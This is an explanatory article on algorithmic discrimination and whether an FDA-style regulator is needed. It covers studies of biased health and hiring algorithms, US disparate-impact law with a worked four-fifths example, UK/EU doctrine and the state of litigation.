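# Should an Agency Like the FDA Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination? New Regulators Compared with Existing Anti-Discrimination Law

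## What is algorithmic discrimination, and how can law act before or after the harm?

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system causes or helps cause unjustifiably worse treatment or outcomes for people with a protected characteristic. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals use software to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, a tenancy or extra medical care, and the software can put a group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it.

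American statutes of the 1960s and 1970s already forbid discrimination in jobs, housing and credit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* that these statutes also apply to decisions made with machine learning, but they think existing law may be inadequate for some of those cases. Some scholars and campaigners want a dedicated regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. The new regulator would test and approve high-risk algorithms before anyone used them. Others think that courts and existing agencies can do the work. Much of the disagreement is about how unfairness gets into software and who can spot it.

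### How a score becomes a decision

An automated decision usually involves two organisations. The developer builds the system, and the deployer, which may be an employer, a lender or a public body, uses it to make decisions about people.

Programmers wrote the rules in older software, but a learned model gets its rule from examples. The developer collects records of past cases, each with facts about a person and an outcome for the model to learn to predict, which engineers call the target or label. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions closely fit the recorded outcomes. The model can then score people who were never in the records.

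*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at pymetrics, a vendor of hiring software. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model using the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative examples. The model gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 became "recommend" and scores below 0.5 became "do not recommend". Hiring managers were unlikely to look further at applicants marked "do not recommend".

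People choose the cut-off, or threshold, separately from the model. If it is 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.51 goes forward and one who scores 0.49 does not. When many applicants score near the cut-off, a group whose average score is only slightly lower can be selected at a much lower rate.

### Where unequal outcomes come from

Eboigbe (2026), in *Disaggregating Code, Data, and Design in the Law of Algorithmic Discrimination*, argues that "AI bias" covers different problems that need different legal answers. A rule that someone deliberately wrote into the code falls under disparate treatment (treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic). A pattern that the system learned from skewed data falls under disparate impact (a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification). The law has only begun to develop a duty to investigate design choices that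 nobody tested.

Written rules are the easiest to find because an investigator can read them. The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026) describes a case that a US regulator settled over software that automatically rejected older job applicants. Medicine has had such rules too. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that race should no longer be used to interpret lung-function tests, after doctors had disproportionately missed lung disease in Black patients.

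Skewed training data can make a model discriminate even if no one writes a discriminatory rule into it. A model that learns from a company's past hires will tend to prefer the kinds of people the company preferred before. Amazon scrapped an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

A badly chosen target is harder to see because the data may be accurate even though they record the wrong thing. Statisticians call this label bias. It arises when a developer wants to predict something that nobody has measured, such as talent or medical need, and uses a measured substitute.

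The substitute in that case is a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. A model's inputs can also be proxies. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes that a home address predicts race with fairly high accuracy in many settings, so a developer who deletes the race column may change very little. The problem is older than computers. American banks once restricted mortgages in particular neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, which they justified by citing risk and which harmed Black residents.

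Finally, a system can fail on people unlike those in its training data. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of face-detection software that performs poorly on Black faces, probably because its developers trained it largely on white ones. A developer can test for this fault only on the people it expects the system to be used on, but the deployer decides who those people are in practice.

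### The health-care algorithm of 2019

The best-documented case of a bad target comes from American hospitals in the 2010s. Many ran programmes that gave patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places were expensive, so hospitals relied on commercial software to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get. The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

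The software used a year of insurance claims, with race left out, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital treated that figure as a measure of need. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to a primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers found that at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group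 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Yet the software predicted costs well, as it was designed to. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including obstacles such as transport and work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Any accurate forecast of spending would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

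The team then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top group | Black patients in its top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
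| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, and none did badly on the others. But the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Doctors' judgement, which might have corrected the scores, made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores.

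The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the detailed findings come from a single algorithm at a single medical centre. However, the national figures show that the product had the same fault elsewhere. It is less certain how many rival products shared it, although cost was the industry's usual target.

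### Hiring software now

That software is a decade old, and the best recent evidence on whether disparities persist comes from hiring. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the recommendations that pymetrics made on about 4 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They applied the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. The vendor passed when all applications were pooled, since its models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applications, a ratio of 0.90. But about 11% of individual positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. The games pymetrics used to assess applicants included no overt questions about race, and the company tried to remove bias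 from every model it built.

The study is unusually valuable because it examines real decisions, but most applicants did not state their race, and the researchers could not tell whether a fairer model would have worked as well for the employers. Games also differ from the newer practice of having a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, read CVs.

The evidence on language models is plentiful and contradictory. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name, and asked whether to offer a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names over Black-sounding ones by 2.12 percentage points, a wider gap than the 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment with human employers. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one in favour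 of Black-sounding names, of up to 3.01 points. The results for gender followed the same course, with most newer models favouring women. The researchers suspect that developers' efforts to correct their models overcorrected at first and then stabilised, which fits the pattern, though they did not test it.

Hiring also involves setting pay, however. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with identical work history but different signs of sex and ethnicity, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model estimated a higher salary for the male version, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Some of that gap came from adjectives that the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, and the models were not the newest. Still, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports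 that, in a single experiment, models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them.

Results for race also vary with the test set-up. In an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious CVs, which its researchers summarise in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models favoured women and marked down Black men. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), assertive language in the job advertisement lowered the scores that six freely downloadable models gave to women.

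Instructing a model to be fair does not reliably remove bias either. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions brought bias close to zero in simple tests. When they added details from the company's careers page, interview rates differed by up to 15%, favouring Black and female candidates. So disparities persist, but their size and even their direction depend on the model, its version, the question and the surrounding text. Anyone certifying such a system has to specify which combination of these the certificate covers.

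### Before use or after harm

Law can act before an algorithm is used or after it causes harm. Rules that apply before use require a developer or deployer to test a system, or get a regulator's approval, before it makes decisions about anyone. Liability lets the system run and holds someone responsible for any harm through complaints, lawsuits or fines. The case against Workday, whose screening software many large employers use, is an example of liability. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports the plaintiff's allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

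In liability cases, courts examine what happened to people, whichever version of the software was running at the time, but someone has to notice the harm first. A Black patient whom the hospital's software passed over could hardly have known that a healthier White patient had the same score, and it took researchers with rare access to the data to find out. The same mistake can also recur wherever the software is used. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models that each served positions at more than one company, so a rejection by one employer guaranteed a rejection by another. Checking the model once, at the developer, seems more efficient than waiting for a lawsuit against each employer.

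But a check before use catches only the problems it tests for. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have cleared the cost-based health algorithm, because cost was measured reliably and the model predicted it well. An examiner had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. Answering that question may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) identified the least biased prediction target for the same health problem from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, which would not be true of the first examiner of a new product.

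The two approaches can be combined, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives firms a reason to test early. Three main institutions could do this work. Courts can apply equality law to algorithms as they do to human decisions, usually after someone who was harmed sues. Sectoral regulators, each responsible for one field, can use their existing powers; the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for instance, enforces US employment discrimination law. Or legislators can create an agency on the FDA's model, which would classify algorithms in every field by risk and keep the riskiest off the market until their developers had produced satisfactory evidence.

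The candidates would also put pressure on different parties. The main US employment statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers creditors, so both apply mostly to deployers. The developer usually chooses the target and the training method, and an approval agency would question the developer directly. But deployers can make some of these choices too, as at pymetrics, where the employer chose which of its staff the model should learn from.

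## What does existing anti-discrimination law require of an algorithm?

Courts ask much the same questions about a machine-learning model as about a written exam, but the questions differ between jobs, housing and credit because Congress passed separate laws for each.

| Statute | Whom it binds | Protected characteristics | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Employers with 15 or more employees, employment agencies, unions | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Smaller employers, independent contractors, age, disability |
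| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, ADEA (1967) | Employers with 20 or more employees, employment agencies, unions | Age, from 40 upwards | Smaller employers, workers under 40 |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Those who sell, let, advertise or finance housing | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability, family status | Age, some small owner-occupied buildings |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, ECOA (1974) | Creditors | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance | Disability, decisions other than credit |
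| Americans with Disabilities Act, ADA (1990) | Employers with 15 or more employees, state and local government, businesses open to the public | Disability | Smaller employers, every other characteristic |

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and plaintiffs rely on those words to sue software vendors. People who work through apps often fall outside the statute. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* gives the example of ride-hailing platforms, which escape liability under Title VII even when they drop drivers because of passenger ratings that may be prejudiced.

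The ADA and the ECOA impose duties that matter particularly for software. The ADA forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities unless the employer shows that the criteria are job-related, and it requires reasonable accommodation. If a video-interview tool marks down a deaf applicant for her speech, she can bring a claim without statistics on other deaf applicants. The ECOA requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific main reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

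Outside these fields, coverage is limited. Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* lists health care, criminal justice and the sale of goods among the areas with no freestanding federal ban on disparate impact. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under it over disparate impact. So a Black patient whom the cost-based hospital software passed over could not have sued for disparate impact under Title VI, however strong the statistical evidence.

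### Disparate treatment

A plaintiff who alleges disparate treatment must show that a protected characteristic was a reason for the decision. Under Title VII, an employer breaks the law if a characteristic such as sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also counted. The plaintiff need not prove hostility, and the employer cannot defend the decision as a business necessity. Title VII makes a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a person of a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for race.

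A program that automatically rejects older applicants falls under this rule, whatever its owner's motive. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta on this theory under the Fair Housing Act, because the company's system sorted users by characteristics such as race and sex and let advertisers use those characteristics to target housing ads.

Learned patterns are harder to classify. Brookings argues that Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool was also a case of disparate treatment, since it penalized signs that an applicant was a woman. A court might not agree, because nobody at Amazon chose that rule. Brookings also suggests that a company that keeps using a tool it knows produces a disparity may be showing intent to discriminate. That would be weak evidence by itself. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the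 Supreme Court required proof that officials acted because of the harm to women and not merely in spite of it.

### Disparate impact, with a worked example

Under the disparate impact doctrine, a plaintiff can prove discrimination without proving intent. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and were not meant to measure ability to do any particular job. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful.

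Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 200 of the men and 70 of the women to a recruiter. A rejected woman sues under Title VII.

**The disparity.** She begins with the selection rates:

- Men: 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%
- Women: 70 ÷ 500 = 14%
- Ratio: 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70

The benchmark is the four-fifths rule from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. This tool would have met the 0.80 threshold if it had passed ten more women, for a total of 80 out of 500, or 16%.

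The ratio takes no account of luck, so her expert will also test whether chance could explain the gap. Across both groups the tool passed 270 of 1,500 people, or 18%. If it treated men and women alike, the standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, would be:

√(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.02104

The actual gap is 0.06, or about 2.85 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about four times in a thousand. The Supreme Court said in 1977 that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist suspect something other than chance, and lower courts commonly use two as a guide.

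The two measures can disagree. If the tool had passed 20 of 100 men and 7 of 50 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would be only 0.9 standard errors. If it had passed 20% of 10,000 men and 17% of 5,000 women, the ratio would be 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap would be 4.4 standard errors. Under the guidelines, a large difference may not count if it rests on small numbers, and a smaller one may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The rule is a guide for enforcement agencies, so an employer that passes it can still be found liable in court.

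The plaintiff must also show that a particular practice caused the disparity, and here she can point to the tool. If she cannot separate the elements of a decision process for analysis, Title VII lets her challenge the process as a whole, which helps when a model combines hundreds of inputs into one score. The employer will probably dispute her comparison. If the job requires a licence that only 900 of the men and 350 of the women hold, and the tool passed only licence holders, the rates among qualified applicants become 22.2% and 20%, and the ratio rises to 0.90. She would then have to challenge the licence requirement instead.

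The employer also cannot rely on hiring enough women at a later stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence against claims by people whom an earlier test eliminated. Under the guidelines, however, agencies should usually not take action over a single component when the overall process shows no adverse impact.

If the plaintiff proves the disparity, the employer must show that the tool is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The statute requires the employer to persuade the court of this as well as produce some evidence. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, puts the test for any screening device as a question: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

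Employers usually answer with a validity study, and the guidelines accept three kinds. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance. A content study shows that the test samples the work, as a typing test does for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait that matters for doing the job well, such as patience. The criterion-related study is the natural choice for a learned model. The employer would compare the scores of people it hired with their later sales, error rates or appraisals.

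It may not be enough for a model to predict its target accurately. A high pymetrics score, for instance, meant that an applicant resembled the client's current staff. An employer using such a model would still need evidence that people who resemble its staff do the job better than others. The guidelines may also require stronger evidence for ranking applicants by score than for setting a pass mark.

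**A less discriminatory alternative.** Even if the employer justifies the tool, the plaintiff can win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Suppose her expert finds that the model penalises gaps in employment, which are more common among women, and retrains it without that input. The new version passes 186 men and 84 women, still 270 in total, and the ratio of women's pass rate to men's rises to 0.90. She must also show that the new version predicts performance about as well and costs no more to run.

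To show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, the plaintiff needs the model or its training data, which the employer or its vendor holds. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures help her slightly by telling employers to look for suitable alternatives as part of any validity study. An employer that never looked may struggle to defend its choice, but the plaintiff still bears the legal burden at this stage.

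The case would proceed differently for other characteristics. Under the ADEA, an employer need only prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the plaintiff cannot win by showing that a better alternative exists. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have also held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims over age at all. The *Uniform Guidelines* cover neither age nor disability, so the four-fifths rule does not officially apply to either.

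### How courts and Congress have changed the test

Courts and Congress have tightened and loosened these three steps for fifty years, mostly by changing how much the employer must prove. *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (Mollica, 2022) describes 1965 to 1976 as a period when courts demanded strict proof of business necessity, even for seniority systems. The Supreme Court loosened the test in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). It required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity and left them with the burden of persuading the court that the employer's justification failed. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved that burden to the employer but still required plaintiffs to identify a practice.

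Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", and the Trump administration has used that gap to narrow disparate-impact liability. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is a formal opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. It treats disparate impact as a way of detecting hidden intent, so a practice can create liability only if it suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and it requires an employer to show only that a practice is a reasonable means to a valid end. Under this reading, the employer in the example above could probably win with a plausible explanation of the score and no validity study.

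The lawyers' argument has some support in Supreme Court decisions. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Fair Housing Act case, the Court accepted disparate-impact claims but warned that defendants might resort to quotas if they weren't given room to explain their policies. The argument is harder to reconcile with the text of Title VII. Congress put the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer in 1991, and a presumption in the employer's favour comes close to returning that burden to the plaintiff.

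For now the opinion mainly affects federal enforcement, and it expressly leaves age claims alone. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that the opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. The EEOC has also announced that it intends to rescind the *Uniform Guidelines*, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Rescission would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but the three steps would remain in the statute.

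### Correcting a tool without breaking the law

Title VII forbids an employer that discovers the 0.70 ratio before anyone sues from fixing it by lowering the pass mark only for women until ten more pass. Since 1991 it has been unlawful to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban protects men and women alike. Adding points to every woman's score would also break it, as would using a program that did either automatically. Lowering the pass mark for everyone would not break the ban, although it might do little to raise the ratio.

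The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* limits what an employer may do with results it already has. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written exams to firefighters seeking promotion. White candidates did better than the others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued and won. The Court held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would have made it liable for disparate impact. A statistical disparity alone did not meet that standard, and the city would also have needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. In 2011 a federal appeals court extended the reasoning to sex discrimination.

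Lawyers disagree about how much *Ricci* restricts software design. On the permissive reading, the firefighters won because the city discarded the results of an exam they had already studied for and taken. The Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Pauline Kim, a law professor, argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that an employer may therefore audit a model and change it for future applicants. Before anyone applies, and so without changing anyone's score, a developer could train several versions, compare their selection rates by race and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that predict performance equally well.

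The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view, that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A developer who dropped the employment-gap input because it did not predict performance would be safe under either reading. Under the stricter one, a developer who chose between two equally accurate models by comparing their results for Black and white applicants would be at risk. The risk would be greater if the developer had used applicants' race during training to reduce the difference in results, even if the finished model never received that information.

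Supporters of the strict reading have not resolved its conflict with Title VII, which makes an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. Nobody can find such an alternative without comparing outcomes between groups, and the Office of Legal Counsel keeps the alternatives step in its own version of the test. If choosing the alternative for its smaller disparity were unlawful, an employer could break the law either by adopting it or by refusing it. The permissive reading avoids this conflict and fits the statute better, at least for changes made before anyone has applied. It is a less secure prediction of how courts will rule, because the Supreme Court in *Ricci* expressly left open whether the Constitution allows race-conscious action even with strong evidence, and federal officials now favour the strict reading.

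In June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith. A firm that corrects its software now has more reason to record a job-related justification.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

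British and EU law draw a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. In most cases no business reason can excuse it, though in Britain an employer may justify direct discrimination on grounds of age. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

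Britain's Equality Act 2010 also reaches further than any single American statute. It protects nine characteristics and covers employers of every size, landlords, schools, shops, hospitals and public authorities. EU law is less consistent. Its race directive extends to health care, education, housing and services, while its rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation apply only to work and vocational training.

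In Britain the rejected woman in the example could use the same selection rates, though the tribunal would have no four-fifths rule to apply as a threshold. She would have to prove a link between the tool and the disadvantage to women, but not the reason for it. The UK Supreme Court held this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where ethnic-minority candidates passed a civil-service test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates and nobody knew why. The ruling makes it easier to challenge software whose workings are hard to explain. Once she proved the link, the employer would have to prove that the tool was proportionate, including why it could not reasonably have used something less discriminatory. In the United States, the plaintiff has to find the less discriminatory alternative.

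The burden of proof can also shift in direct discrimination cases. If a claimant proves facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer loses unless it proves that the characteristic played no part. By contrast, an American plaintiff who relies on circumstantial evidence normally bears the burden of proving intent throughout. The European Court of Justice applied a similar idea in *Danfoss* (1989), holding that where a pay system lacks transparency and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), however, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the burden does not shift until the claimant has proved facts that support an inference of discrimination.

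Employers can justify indirect discrimination but usually not direct discrimination, so whether they can defend using a proxy for a protected characteristic depends largely on how the law classifies it. Philipp Hacker, in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), treats most algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, since developers rarely instruct a model to use a protected characteristic and a proxy seldom matches one exactly. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth reply in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to assume this, and that some learned proxies amount to direct discrimination.

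The older cases support this argument. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free, when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination against a man of 61, although the council meant no harm, because the pension age itself depended on sex. In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, an electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres up, out of residents' reach, in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The European Court of Justice said that this could be direct discrimination, even against a resident who was not Roma, if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin.

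Using a postcode is unlikely to count as direct discrimination under *James*, since people of every ethnicity live in most districts. Amazon's tool is a harder case. Most women's CVs do not contain the word "women's", but nearly everyone the tool marked down for it would have been a woman. The European Court has long treated refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, although most women applicants are not pregnant. By that logic, it should not matter that the tool did not mark down every woman. Hacker's view still seems right for most models, which combine many weak clues and rarely rely on one that reveals the characteristic.

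European legislatures have not settled what anti-discrimination law requires of algorithms. Germany is reforming its general equality act, and Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("A new law for yesterday"), criticise the draft for ignoring algorithmic discrimination. They cite a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account after its identity check failed to recognise his face. This could have happened without anyone at the company intending it or the software recording his race.

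## Why are algorithmic cases hard to win under existing law?

The rejected woman in the hiring example above knew that a tool had screened her. She also had the selection rates for men and women, and an expert who could retrain the model. Few real plaintiffs start with any of these advantages, and those who obtain them may still lose when the employer justifies its tool.

Few cases have gone far enough to test the law. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, searched legal databases and public records up to May 2025. They found 15 US civil enforcement actions, counting private lawsuits, government cases and complaints to regulators.

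| Position in May 2025 | Actions |
|---|---|
| Settled | SafeRent (tenant scores), Rite Aid (facial recognition in shops), iTutor (automatic rejection of older applicants), Meta (housing ads), Allstate (insurance prices), New York parole board (risk scores) |
| Undecided | Workday (job screening), State Farm (fraud checks on insurance claims), Meta (job ads), Tenant Turner (bookings to view homes), CoreLogic (tenant screening, on appeal) |
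| Closed, dismissed or cleared | Facebook (life-insurance ads), a scheme that matches doctors to psychiatry training, Apple Card (credit limits) |
| Listed as settled but also described as ongoing | Navy Federal Credit Union (mortgages) |

No court had issued a final judgment that an algorithm unlawfully discriminated in any of the 15 cases. Plaintiffs and regulators still won changes through settlements. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and promised to change how it scores tenants who hold housing vouchers, and Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition. A success rate cannot be calculated from the list because many court filings and agency records never reach a searchable database.

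### When a biased model predicts well

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, gave the best-known account of why an employer might win. Barocas had made the argument to the EEOC a year earlier, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). To defend a learned model as a business necessity, an employer has to show that the trait the model predicts matters for the job and that the scores predict that trait.

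An employer can usually meet the first requirement by choosing a sensible trait, such as sales or length of service. It will often meet the second almost automatically, because training searches past records for whatever predicts that trait, and few firms would keep a model that failed to predict it. Courts differ on how strictly to read "necessity", but some require only a significant correlation with job performance, which a model can have without being very accurate.

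Some models discriminate because they are, in Barocas and Selbst's words, "too good". Evolv, a company that helped employers reduce staff turnover, found that distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of who would leave. Distance can also be a proxy for race. Evolv dropped the variable, but other companies kept it. An employer that uses it has a genuine business reason and a correct prediction, and the doctrine sets no clear point at which the correlation with race becomes too strong.

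Other models discriminate because their data are wrong. These can also be hard to challenge, because the data used to validate them may contain the same errors. Suppose managers have always marked women half a point below men for the same work, and an employer trains a model on those appraisals. The model will learn to score women lower. To validate it, the employer compares its scores with later appraisals by the same managers and finds a close match, so the bias makes the model look more accurate. Barocas and Selbst point out that the employer has no unbiased record to check it against.

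The plaintiff could still win by proposing a less discriminatory alternative, such as a repaired model. But she would first have to identify the fault and show that the employer refuses to fix it. An employer that bought packaged software may be unable to change it. Barocas and Selbst thought that only a much stricter test of necessity would reliably catch faulty models, and that such a test would nearly end the use of data mining in hiring, an outcome they did not want.

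The plaintiff in the appraisal example has a better chance than this suggests. Under the *Uniform Guidelines*, employers are supposed to examine supervisors' ratings for bias before relying on them, so her expert could attack the validity study itself, at least until the EEOC carries out its plan to rescind the guidelines. *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a reply to Barocas and Selbst, is written as the judgment of an invented court, which goes further and requires an employer whose model has a disparate impact to show that the model predicts performance and to explain why. Title VII's wording could support that reading, since it puts the burden of proof on the employer. Barocas and Selbst's pessimism therefore depends on judges accepting a correlation with a plausible measure of performance without asking how the measure came about.

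### When records make proof easier

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) is more hopeful about proving algorithmic discrimination. It argues that discrimination by people is hard to prove because they may lie about their reasons or not know them. Although reading a model's code would not reveal how it treats people, an expert can change one fact about an applicant and run the model again, which is impossible with a manager's decision.

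In one hypothetical case, a real-estate company has hired fewer women than men. If managers made the choices, the company can say that it valued experience, which the men had more of, and the plaintiff can call this an excuse. The court has little to go on besides the managers' testimony. If the company used an algorithm, the plaintiff's lawyers can ask for the model, the program that trained it and the data.

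The experts first compare similar men and women and find that the model treats them alike. They then find that the model's target, sales in an employee's first year, puts women at a disadvantage. When they retrain the model to predict sales over two years, the disadvantage disappears and the firm's total sales barely change. The employer would now struggle to defend its original target.

Access also lets the experts trace a gap to its source. The gap may come from the target, the inputs, a rule that uses sex directly, or a model that predicts its target badly. It may also come from outside the software, for instance because one group went to worse schools. The law treats these causes differently, and they are often impossible to separate in human decisions.

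New York's investigation of the Apple Card shows that the method can also clear a firm. After customers complained that women received lower credit limits than men, the state's financial regulator examined lending data from Goldman Sachs, the card's bank. According to Chien and colleagues, the bank could identify the factors, such as income or missed payments, behind each decision that customers had complained about. A regression analysis found no unlawful disparity, but the regulator criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

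Kleinberg and colleagues' argument depends on firms storing the training data and every other component of the model, and letting outsiders test them. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They repeated the condition in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020). According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, they expect firms to object to the cost of storage and to exposing trade secrets.

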